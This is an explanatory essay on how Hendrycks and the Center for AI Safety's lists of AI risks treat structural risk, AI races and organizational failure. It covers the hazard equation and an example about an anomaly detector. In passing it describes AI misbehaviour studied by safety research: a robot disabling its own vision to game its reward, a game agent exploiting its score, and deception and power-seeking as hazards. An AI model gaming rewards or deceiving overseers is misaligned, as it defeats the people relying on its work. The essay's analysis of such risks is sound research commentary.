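# Systemic safety, AI races and organizational failure in the Center for AI Safety's lists of AI risks

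## What is structural risk, and why would a list of safety problems leave it out?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how the technology changes people's situations and incentives, rather than mainly from a single accident or ill-intentioned user. Suppose two companies each release a system before their own engineers think it is ready, because each expects the other to release first. Neither company wants the resulting danger, but neither can remove it by being careful alone. AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, and its best-known early agenda dealt with faults in a single system. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and several co-authors published lists of safety problems and risks that also covered the companies and governments around the system. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco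 nonprofit that produced the last of these lists.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The usual reference for structural risk is *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article published in February 2019 on the law and security site Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into two kinds, misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses the technology unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone forges a video of a politician or turns a drone into a flying bomb. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

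Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident both pick out only the last step in a causal chain. An analyst of misuse looks for a culprit to deter, and an analyst of accidents looks for an engineer who should have been more patient or competent. Both assume that changing one agent's behavior would make the harm much less likely, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought false in many situations. A better person in the same position there would face the same pressure, so the risk would stay roughly the same. They compared such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

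Zwetsloot and Dafoe's simplest example was the First World War. According to one prominent account of its origins, Europe's interlocking railway schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how structural risk can arise but doesn't show how often it does.

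AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to track, a government that only wanted to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Any war that followed might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is.

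Existing institutions also affect the safety of AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

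The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later named the vehicle's operator as the probable cause, because she was supposed to watch the road but was looking at a phone throughout the trip. It also listed contributing failures at the company: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all of these company failures to an "inadequate safety culture", meaning the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously an organization's members treat safety. The board's emphasis on the company's own habits is compatible with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's emphasis on competition and career pressure, but Hendrycks and co-authors would later treat the two as separate sources of catastrophe.

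The Tempe case also doesn't fully fit the avalanche image. One person's behavior did matter, since an attentive operator might well have saved the pedestrian's life. The structural claim has to be that, with the same incentives and slack supervision, another operator would sooner or later have looked away too.

People who work on AI risk have argued over the word "structural". In a forum discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that "accident" leaves room for blame, since people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like a claim that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, so a negligent company could use the term to avoid blame. Another commenter worried about harms that nobody intends but somebody negligently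 allows, which don't fit neatly under either accident or misuse. Most real disasters involve a mix of bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives, so the division into accident, misuse and structural risk is more useful for finding the different causes of one event than for sorting events into categories.

### What a problem list does for a field

A young technical field has no agreed set of problems to work on. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) gave this as one reason for the list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They wrote that researchers recognized that safety was important, but that "it is often unclear what problems to prioritize". A published list gives researchers problems to start on and a way to explain to colleagues why their work counts as safety research. It also defines, less deliberately, what falls outside the field.

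*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was the most influential list of safety problems before 2021. It set out five research problems, each with suggested experiments. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives". Within days, Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, recommended the paper as a guide to the research the organization would be "most excited to fund". His post, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Karnofsky, 2016), disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organization, so the funder's priorities and the list had probably influenced each other before the paper came out.

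Students meet the same material through the AI safety community. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how that community forms and passes on its ideas, begins with a composite portrait of an undergraduate who joins a reading group, follows online forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. The study treats research papers as one of four main channels that sustain the community. The other three are forums and career advice, forecasting, and prize competitions. The 2016 list is still used to introduce the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents AI safety through the list's problems before turning to Hendrycks and co-authors as people who "scope 'safety' more widely".

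### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrated each kind with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
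|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, because its reward depends on there being no visible mess |
| The objective is right, but checking against it is costly | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the candy wrappers, because it can seldom ask the owners |
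| The objective is right, but learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try out a new mopping strategy on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right, but learning goes badly | Robustness to distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

Every problem in the table involves only a designer and one machine. The paper compares side effects to "negative externalities", the economist's term for costs that fall on other people, but those are costs imposed by the robot's actions. The table has no row for the costs a company imposes on the public by deciding to deploy the robot early.

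Amodei and colleagues acknowledged these other matters but treated them as separate from their main subject. Near the end of their paper, they listed "related problems", including abuse (another name for misuse) and policy, by which they meant predicting and responding to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. They said that research on these topics had "both urgency and great promise". They also remarked in passing that people in public discussions often use "AI safety" to mean mitigating accident risk, and a reader could easily come away thinking the two are the same.

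The 2016 definition of an accident partly explains the omission. It requires a departure from what the designer intended, and the railways of 1914 worked as their designers intended, so a harm of that type cannot be an accident under this definition, however many people it kills. The choice of problems narrowed the list further. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today", and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, explained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". A researcher can count the vases a simulated robot breaks in a simulated office, but it is much harder to think of a comparable experiment for a chief executive who may close a division.

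Leaving structural risk out is defensible because machine learning researchers were listing problems they could solve. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves thought that structural causes called for social scientists and historians, and for norms and institutions that no laboratory could build alone. Dividing the work this way does no harm as long as someone studies the structural causes and the technical researchers describe their own problems correctly.

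Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, doubted the second condition. They matched three of the five problems with real incidents. The Tempe crash fell under safe exploration, since Uber was collecting training data on public roads, and at first it looked like a known technical difficulty, the absent supervisor. But Uber already had a remedy for that, since managers could review operators' behavior after the fact, and they rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automatic steering at any moment, a safeguard engineers call safe interruptibility, but had come to rely on the system too much to be ready. Under side effects, Raji and Dobbe discussed a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest that improved film recommendations but exposed customers' private viewing records. They used it to argue that those who control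 a system sometimes knowingly choose priorities that conflict with other people's interests, which an analysis that assumes a well-meaning designer would miss.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that such failures belong to a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organizations and rules that operate it. Their evidence is limited to a handful of cases they chose by hand for a workshop paper. They also put the Tempe finding more strongly than the NTSB did, calling safety culture the official cause when the board had said it underlay the contributing factors. The cases do establish that a safety feature can work as designed and still save nobody. A researcher with only the 2016 vocabulary would have some trouble explaining why.

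*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, makes the same complaint ten years after the 2016 list. It argues that most safety research still tries to improve components and models, while safety also depends on "people, organizations, incentives, and environments." The simplest definition of AI safety doesn't require that emphasis. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined this definition, on which a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. By that standard, easing the pressure on two rival companies counts as much as fixing a robot's reward. But they argued that the definition is in tension with how researchers and organizations talk about AI safety. If they are right, what counts as AI safety is largely a matter of convention, and an influential list could change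 it.

### Hendrycks's lists and the Center for AI Safety

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2021 list, had also co-written the 2016 paper. Hendrycks and Steinhardt listed Berkeley as their affiliation, Nicholas Carlini listed Google, and Schulman listed OpenAI. CAIS did not yet exist, so the list is strictly a forerunner of the center's own lists. It covered three areas of work on models and added a fourth, eventually named "systemic safety", on using machine learning to reduce hazards in the setting where AI systems run.

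Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022. Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. Its year-end review, *AISN #28* (2023), divided its work into research, field-building and advocacy, on the view that neither research nor regulation is enough without the other. Field-building means bringing people into safety research and giving them what they need to do it, such as courses and computing power. On the center's website, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, Hendrycks says that preventing extreme risks "requires more than just technical work". In June 2023 Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which divided the sources of catastrophe into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs.

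By then CAIS was famous for a single sentence, released on 30 May 2023, which held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. More than 700 researchers and public figures have now signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that carries the sentence, it is meant to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The sentence doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, so a signatory could be thinking of a machine that escapes control, a terrorist with a designed virus,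 or an arms race that nobody wanted.

Finding the mechanisms requires looking at the lists and what became of them. Did Hendrycks and co-authors put structural ideas into these texts, or did they mainly list accidents and misuse under broader headings? Did CAIS and other institutions pass those ideas on to the students and researchers they trained and funded? Did technical researchers then work on anything different?

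## What did the 2021 list mean by "external" and later "systemic" safety?

The fourth area on the 2021 list concerned the surroundings of AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues first called it "External Safety", then "Systemic Safety" from 2022. Their starting point was that machine learning (ML) systems "do not exist in a vacuum". A well-made model can still do great harm if an attacker takes over the computer it runs on, or if the officials who control it misread a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues said they were broadening the scope of the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues.

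### Four areas and a change of name

The other three areas deal with the model itself. Robustness research aims to build models that can handle attackers and rare events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. Monitoring research gives human operators ways to notice misuse and hidden behavior, such as a face-recognition lock that lets in an intruder wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Alignment research tries to give models goals that match human values and to stop them from exploiting a flawed measure of success. In one boat-racing game, for example, an AI player got a high score by driving the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. According to the paper's overview table, External Safety meant using ML against "risks to how ML systems are handled", such as cyberattacks.

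Hendrycks and colleagues submitted the first version of the paper on 28 September 2021. They revised it on 30 October and 25 December that year, and on 29 April and 16 June 2022. The name was still "External Safety" in the December version and changed to "Systemic Safety" in the April version. CAIS's *AI Safety Research* page lists the paper among the center's own conceptual research, although the paper is older than the center.

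The research proposals hardly changed. Under both names, the section proposed ML for cybersecurity and ML to help leaders make better decisions, mentioned the same two possible additions, and gave the same reason for leaving out policy. Some passages seem to have changed little beyond the term itself. The paper's passage on the Cold War originally concluded that "external safety issues can make technologies unsafe". When Hendrycks summarized the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2023, he used almost the same sentence, with "systemic issues" in place of "external safety issues".

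Hendrycks and co-authors don't seem to have explained the new name anywhere, but the rest of the abstract suggests a likely reason. The revision also changed the description of alignment from "steering ML systems" to "reducing inherent model hazards". Robustness and monitoring already meant withstanding and identifying hazards, so the abstract now described all four areas by what researchers do about hazards. Systemic safety became the counterpart of alignment, dealing with "systemic hazards" in the organization or society around the model rather than dangers inside it. The revision looks more like an effort to make the wording consistent than a change of mind about what researchers should do.

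The new name can mislead, though, because the category includes only work that uses ML as the tool, not all work that makes institutions handle AI better. A legislator who drafts a better liability law may well reduce a systemic hazard but isn't doing systemic safety research.

The area also deals mostly with how an insecure or turbulent setting makes an AI system "fail or be misdirected". Zwetsloot and Dafoe were mainly interested in how AI affects the situation that governments and companies face. The two ideas overlap where AI makes cyberattacks easier, which was part of the case for the first of the area's two research problems.

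### Machine learning for cyberdefense

AI systems run alongside ordinary software, which has security holes. An attacker who gets in through one can take control of an autonomous system without finding any fault in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues also thought some models would be too dangerous to spread, so their owners would need computers that thieves can't get into. Both points would hold even if AI were bad at hacking.

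*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also argued that AI might become very good at hacking. Hacking took specialized skill in 2021, but the paper warned that it could require far less if someone fine-tuned a leading model for it, meaning trained the model further on that task. Defenders usually try to make attacks expensive, which would work badly if AI gave attackers many more options that cost next to nothing. Attackers might then gain the kind of advantage they already had over ML models themselves. Since cyberattacks can destroy physical infrastructure such as power grids, the paper warned of "a looming threat to international security". It acknowledged that the severity of the risk was speculative and noted that there was very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity.

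Some of the cyberdefense proposals would help before an attack begins. ML systems could search code for vulnerabilities, feed programs unexpected inputs to see whether they break, and eventually write the patches. Other proposals would help during an attack. A system could notice intruders and impersonators, recognize disguised malicious code, or detect programs sending data when they shouldn't. ML might also predict the next phase of an attack. Researchers could judge the warnings by how early they come, how many are correct, how many attacks they catch, and how well the system explains them. ML researchers already know how to measure these quantities, so cyberdefense fits easily into a technical list.

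Because attackers can use some of the same methods, the authors advised researchers to focus on techniques that are "clearly defensive". Not all of their own proposals are, since a program that finds a flaw for the owner to fix will find the same flaw for an attacker.

Most of this threat also falls under misuse. The structural part is that the balance between attack and defense could shift. If attacking became much easier than defending, every government, even one with no plans to attack anyone, would have more to fear from its rivals.

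### Forecasting and advice for leaders

The Cold War is the paper's best example of a danger that lies outside the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that nuclear weapons were "a reliable and dependable technology", yet misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls, which more reliable weapons would not have prevented. They thought that future crises might be similarly risky as militaries turned ML into weapons, and that reliable AI systems would not keep people safe if the institutions in charge of them made poor decisions. The argument resembles the one about the European railways of 1914.

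"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposes building tools for political leaders and military command centers. One kind would forecast events over the next few months or years, such as wars and epidemics. People already do this for a living, and their clients can score them on accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of many events will see about 70% of them happen. The hope was that an ML system could take in more information than a person, work faster, and be nonpartisan.

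The other kind of tool would advise leaders who don't yet know what to ask. In a crisis, it could bring up similar past cases and show how often they ended badly. Later versions might identify the people with a stake in the decision, suggest options, and point out trade-offs. Such a tool might also reveal risks that the leaders hadn't thought of, whereas forecasting refines estimates of risks that somebody has already defined.

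"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" suggested testing a forecasting system by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts the event. It also warned that leaders might rely too much on an accurate tool, and that designers would have to present forecasts in a way that doesn't encourage risk-taking. For example, a general who trusts a forecast that the enemy will back down may take a gamble he would have avoided if he were uncertain.

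In a crisis that could lead to war, accurate forecasts may calm two governments that each overestimate the other's hostility. But they could make both governments move sooner if each correctly sees an advantage in moving first. In July 1914, a general who knew the enemy's mobilization plans perfectly would have had a strong reason to mobilize first. The paper's Cold War example stresses misunderstanding, which better information can correct.

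A forecasting tool may also give one side an advantage over another. The paper's references include a 2021 US military notice about a "global information dominance experiment". Judging by the name, the organizers probably didn't intend to share it with their rivals.

### Competition without a research problem

In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues named competitive pressure as a source of hazard, along with starting safety research too late and the unfamiliar complexity of ML systems. Their main example was Boeing's 737 MAX. By their account, Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, took shortcuts on safety and put pressure on inspectors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

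The authors didn't expect regulation alone to solve the problem. Governments almost always wait until after a catastrophe to write strict safety rules, companies lobby against them, and officials worry that foreign competitors will build better systems in the meantime.

The alignment section of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* opens with a second structural passage, which warns that companies may set the goals of powerful AI systems, and that some companies have had incentives to destroy rainforests or to tell customers that cigarettes are healthy. The paper argues that making companies pay for the damage they do wouldn't fully solve this, because the economy as a whole roughly maximizes material wealth, and more wealth stops bringing more happiness after a certain point. It then moves on, saying that technical problems would remain "even if societal issues are resolved".

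None of the research problems in the paper is about competition between developers, such as how rival companies could agree to wait for each other or how a regulator could tell whether they had kept the agreement. The closest material is a short paragraph of possible additions to the fourth area. It gives one sentence each to two ideas that bear directly on competition: researchers might build auditing tools that help regulators oversee the ML industry, or use ML to help people cooperate. For cooperation, the paper cites work whose first author, Allan Dafoe, had also co-written the article on structural risk.

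*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposed a stronger safety research community as the remedy for competitive pressure. A company skips a safety measure because it takes time and money that rivals may not spend. If researchers have already worked out how to do it, the measure takes less of both, and the company is under less pressure to skip it. Regulators can also set higher standards when ready-made solutions exist. For example, they can't sensibly require companies to use a reliable detector of hidden backdoors before one has been invented.

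The authors knew that this left a lot out. They wrote that policy and governance work would be "integral to safe deployment", and conceded that "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems, has limits. They kept to empirical ML because they expected most readers to be technical ML researchers. Their definition of ML safety research also began with "ML research", which excluded any other kind of work.

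This choice has considerable merit. A doctoral student in ML can start building an intrusion detector right away but has no standing to negotiate a truce between OpenAI and Google. The detector will also be useful with or without a truce. A list of problems in competition law would probably have attracted few ML researchers, and those who worked on them might have done it poorly.

But making safety easier doesn't end the competition. Suppose a safety check delays a product by six months, and new research cuts the delay to one. A company whose rival will launch next week still loses by waiting. A company whose rival is a year behind could have waited six months anyway. The research helps companies between these extremes the most. There may be many of them, but the companies in the tightest race, which are the most tempted to skip the check, get the least help. A company could also use the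 five months it saves to make the product more powerful.

Boeing is also a weak example of the need for more safety research. Commercial aviation already had expert safety engineers, detailed rules and inspectors, and according to the authors, Boeing pressured the inspectors. A shortage of safety research doesn't seem to have been the main problem there, or at Uber before the Tempe crash. Still, aviation could hardly have become as safe as it is without decades of the kind of engineering research the authors wanted for ML. Safety research gives companies and regulators something to adopt, but the list had almost nothing for a researcher who wanted to know what would make a company adopt it.

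### What different readers learned about the fourth area

The blog summary of the list, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), was published that October. It explained robustness, monitoring and alignment with pictures and examples but left out the fourth area, External Safety. Hendrycks presented the post as a preview of part of the paper, and another copy of it has an extra sentence mentioning that the full paper also covers External Safety. People who read only the summary saw problems about models and nothing about Boeing or the Cold War.

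The 2023 summary for the Montreal institute was more complete. Hendrycks opened with the 737 MAX crashes, mainly to argue for designing for safety before a disaster forces people to, and described both research directions in systemic safety. The research problems again did not include competition.

The choice of audience explains some of this. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks said that the paper was written for the ML research community and that over a third of that community should work on safety. For that to happen, the main discussions of safety couldn't stay within effective altruism, a small movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, and the field needed problems that would gradually win support among researchers outside it.

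Hendrycks and a collaborator later explained the same areas on the effective altruists' forum, in the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They noted that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They explained how each area might reduce that risk, and they made cooperation, previously a possible addition, a full part of systemic safety. They also rated each area from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how easily researchers could make progress), and listed criticisms, including some they didn't share.

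| Part of systemic safety | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | How it might reduce existential risk | One criticism on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefense | 2 | 3 | 3 | Attackers steal or hijack fewer AI systems, and cyberattacks are less likely to set off a war between great powers | Funders would have to discourage work that improves attacks |
| Forecasting and advice | 2 | 3 | 2 | Leaders make fewer rash decisions in a crisis | Relying on forecasts gives a false sense of security |
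| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | AI systems act together to restrain one that seeks power | Cooperation is too close to collusion |

The structural reasoning is much more explicit in the post than in the paper. Hendrycks and the collaborator argued that cyberattacks could cause conflict between great powers, which gives governments a reason to look for ever more devastating weapons, including AI weapons. Better defenses would make cyberwarfare less tempting. To keep the research from helping attackers, they favored programs that detect attacks over programs that automatically break into systems to test them.

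Forecasting gained a new purpose that applies directly to a race between developers. A company may release a system hastily because it overestimates how far ahead its rivals are, and a better forecast could correct that mistake. If the company's estimate is right, a better forecast will only confirm it.

Cooperative AI comes closest to structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it. The post imagined a world in which every superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, is perfectly loyal to one person. Even without malfunction or malice, the owners and their machines could still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies", in which each acts sensibly and all of them lose. However, the proposed research was mostly about the character of AI agents. Researchers might train agents to help strangers and return favors, or build reputation systems for them. None of that would directly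 help two companies each deciding whether to release a system too early.

Hendrycks and his collaborator discussed competition between developers elsewhere in the post, as an obstacle to a different line of research, training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. They listed the objection that no military would want such a model "unless there is international coordination". They also said that these techniques would have to hold up against competitive pressure, but proposed no separate research on reducing that pressure.

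The ratings suggest that they considered the paper's two original proposals, cyberdefense and forecasting, useful but secondary. Only three of the twelve areas they scored got fewer than three dots for importance, and these were two of them. They explained that reckless groups that fail to steal a dangerous system might build one themselves, and that better judgment among leaders "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own".

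## What theory of accidents supports these categories?

Systemic safety rests on the idea that researchers can make a catastrophe less likely without fixing the particular fault that would cause it. Hendrycks and his co-authors took this idea from safety engineering, which aims to prevent deadly accidents in systems such as chemical plants and aircraft. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used the discipline's vocabulary to write a guide for ML researchers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The same year, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for the idea at more length in a series of forum posts, *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They complained that researchers doing mathematical work on future AI and safety teams at AI companies did not take the social causes of accidents seriously enough.

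### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. An inherent hazard belongs to the system itself, like the toxic materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the organization or society around the system, for example from careless management. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems are in the hazard's way, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. They combine these terms in one equation:

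Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common the danger is. A company can reduce the risk from a chemical leak by using milder chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from towns (exposure), or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

The equation also shows how each of the four research areas reduces risk. Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure by giving operators early warning, and alignment reduces inherent hazard. Systemic safety reduces all three factors. Better cyberdefense, for instance, makes a laboratory's computers less vulnerable, keeps thieves from spreading dangerous models, and gives governments less reason to develop AI weapons.

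On inherent hazards, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who wrote an article called "What you don't have, can't leak". A plant that stores less poison needs fewer safeguards. The closest equivalent for AI would be to build a weaker system, or not to build the dangerous one at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead treat alignment research as the way to reduce inherent hazard, which presupposes that somebody will build the system.

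Nobody can calculate a risk with this equation. The paper calls it "notional" and explains that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Exposure to a deceptive AI has no unit, and there are no past existential catastrophes to base an estimate on. A longer version divides by people's ability to cope, which might be zero after they lose control of a strong AI. The risk is then "limitlessly great", which doesn't help anyone choose between two research projects. The equation works better as a checklist. A researcher who has thought only about making a model less dangerous might use it to ask who is exposed to the model and how well they could withstand it.

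### Nines of reliability

Reliability is easier to put into numbers. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k "nines" of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 99% of the time has two nines of reliability, because it fails with probability 0.01 and the base-10 logarithm of 0.01 is −2. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three. Over 10,000 uses, the third nine cuts failures from about 100 to about 10. Hendrycks and Mazeika took the measure from the mathematician Terence Tao.

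Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that no number of nines of reliability (99.9% is three nines) is enough for existential risk, as it would be for most machines, because humanity can't survive even one failure. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, which they admitted was a simplistic assumption, each additional nine makes civilization last ten times longer on average. Cutting the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, for example, raises the average from about 100 years to about 1,000. They concluded that adding nines "does not suffer steeply diminishing returns".

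The value of each added nine of safety depends on what one counts. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving the next century. One more nine cuts the yearly risk to 0.1% and raises that chance to about 90%, and another raises it to about 99%. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the second improvement is worth much less than the first, and it may well take more resources. But counting nines does encourage researchers to look for steady improvements, since no number of nines amounts to perfect safety.

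### The argument against root causes

Accident investigators have often worked backward from a failure to the "root cause" that set it off. Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that this works only if causes form a chain. In real organizations, causes also form loops. Suppose a plant cuts its inspections to save money and nothing goes wrong for a year. The managers take this as proof that the inspections weren't needed, and cut them again. When a valve fails, an investigator can call it the root cause, but replacing it won't stop the next accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore called safety an "emergent property" of a sociotechnical system, meaning that it depends on how the parts work together.

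These categories draw heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised on hazardous technologies in many industries. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A pilot controls an aircraft, a manager supervises the pilot, and a regulator supervises the airline. Each controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate idea of how what it controls behaves. Accidents often happen when that idea is wrong, as when a regulator believes that an airline is still doing checks it has quietly dropped. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives a fuller account of Leveson's theory.

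Hendrycks and Woodside applied this argument to AI safety, where researchers often asked how a project would directly prevent some specific catastrophe. They thought this question filtered out valuable work. They compared indirect causes to smoking. A doctor can't prove that cigarettes caused one patient's cancer, but quitting is still a good way to avoid cancer. They acknowledged that doctors have statistics on millions of smokers, while nobody can run a trial on existential catastrophes, so they proposed relying on factors that had mattered in other dangerous industries. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker because it applies only if AI development is similar enough to those industries.

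A reader of the posts made a different objection. Breaking a complicated system into parts can still work, the reader argued, as when epidemiologists model the spread of a disease and get useful statistical predictions. The reader also noticed that Hendrycks and Woodside's own advice consisted largely of lists of separate factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide contains a similar list:

| Systemic factor | How it affects safety |
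|---|---|
| Safety culture | The people who build the system take danger seriously, or they don't |
| Cost of safety features | Designers are more likely to include cheap ones |
| Monitoring tools | Bad alarms teach operators to ignore warnings |
| Inspection and maintenance | Faults last longer when companies cut back on them |
| Safety team resources | A company may have no safety team, or one with too few people or too little computing power and data |
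| The field's incentives | Researchers may or may not earn recognition for safety work that doesn't make AI more capable |
| Leadership judgement | Unwise or badly informed leaders miss dangers |
| Productivity and competition pressure | Teams cut corners and ignore troubling signs |
| Social pressure and regulation | Companies fix known failures and behave more safely |

Hendrycks and Mazeika quote Leveson's view that anyone who hopes to prevent accidents should repair safety culture before any other factor. The quotation, from a workshop talk, is an expert's judgement rather than a measured result. The factors also affect one another. Another reader asked who would enforce a safety culture while Google competed with Facebook and the United States with China, since whoever adopted one would fall behind. According to Dobbe, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that organizations drift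 toward greater risk in predictable ways, especially under pressure to cut costs. This finding supports the reader's worry. If Rasmussen is right, a company can't build a good safety culture once and then rely on it.

### Three scopes

Hendrycks and Mazeika also sorted risks by where they arise, adapting a scheme from a 2001 US Defense Department review and the 2021 list. AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely, and include attacks on the model and abilities that appear without warning. Operational risks concern whether an organization can run the system safely. They include ignored alarms, stolen models, weak safety culture and competitive pressure. Institutional and societal risks concern whether the institutions with power over AI act prudently, and include an AI arms race.

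The operational scope looks like an early version of the organizational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), and the institutional and societal scope looks like an early version of its AI race category. The match isn't exact, because the 2022 guide put competitive pressure on a company under operational risk, while the 2023 overview made competition between companies part of the AI race.

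The guide's discussion of eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" contains more of the later reasoning about races. Most of the eight concern the model, such as deception and power-seeking, but two describe how competition could lead to a bad outcome even if nobody wanted it. Under "weaponization", Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that if the country with the most intelligent AI gains a strategic advantage, countries may find it hard not to build ever stronger AI weapons. Under "enfeeblement", meaning that people lose the skills and knowledge to govern themselves, they suggested that organizations might hand control to AI systems "in order to keep up".

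### An alarm that nobody checks

In a made-up example, a company runs an AI model for customers in 10,000 sessions a day, and somebody uses one of those sessions to plan an attack. The company has an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual behavior. It catches 99% of dangerous sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones, so the staff get about 101 alarms a day, almost all of them false. They only have time to check ten, picked more or less at random, so they have about a one in ten chance of stopping the attack.

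Suppose an engineer improves the detector so that it catches 99.9% of dangerous sessions instead of 99%. The staff still stop the attack about one time in ten. If the engineer instead reduces false alarms from 1% of harmless sessions to 0.1%, the staff get about eleven alarms a day, can check nearly all of them, and stop the attack about nine times in ten. Hiring ten times as many reviewers would work slightly better.

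The model's usefulness to attackers is an inherent hazard. The detector is supposed to reduce the public's exposure to it, but only can if somebody responds to its alarms. The reviewers' habit of ignoring alarms is a systemic hazard and an operational risk. If the company keeps its review team small because its rivals do, the problem is also institutional and societal in scope. Leveson, as Dobbe reports, sees operator error as "a product of the environment in which it occurs", whereas an investigator looking for a root cause would probably blame the reviewer who skipped the alarm.

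An ML researcher can reduce the false alarms, but only a manager can hire more reviewers, and no single company can remove the pressure its rivals create. Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection as an example four times in their guide, each time describing an improvement to the detector. They say better detectors can reduce alarm fatigue, make maintenance cheaper and one day be simple enough for regulators to require. They use a theory about whole organizations mainly to explain why technical work matters, which suits their audience but makes the theory's advice for managers and governments easy to miss.

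### Risk sheets

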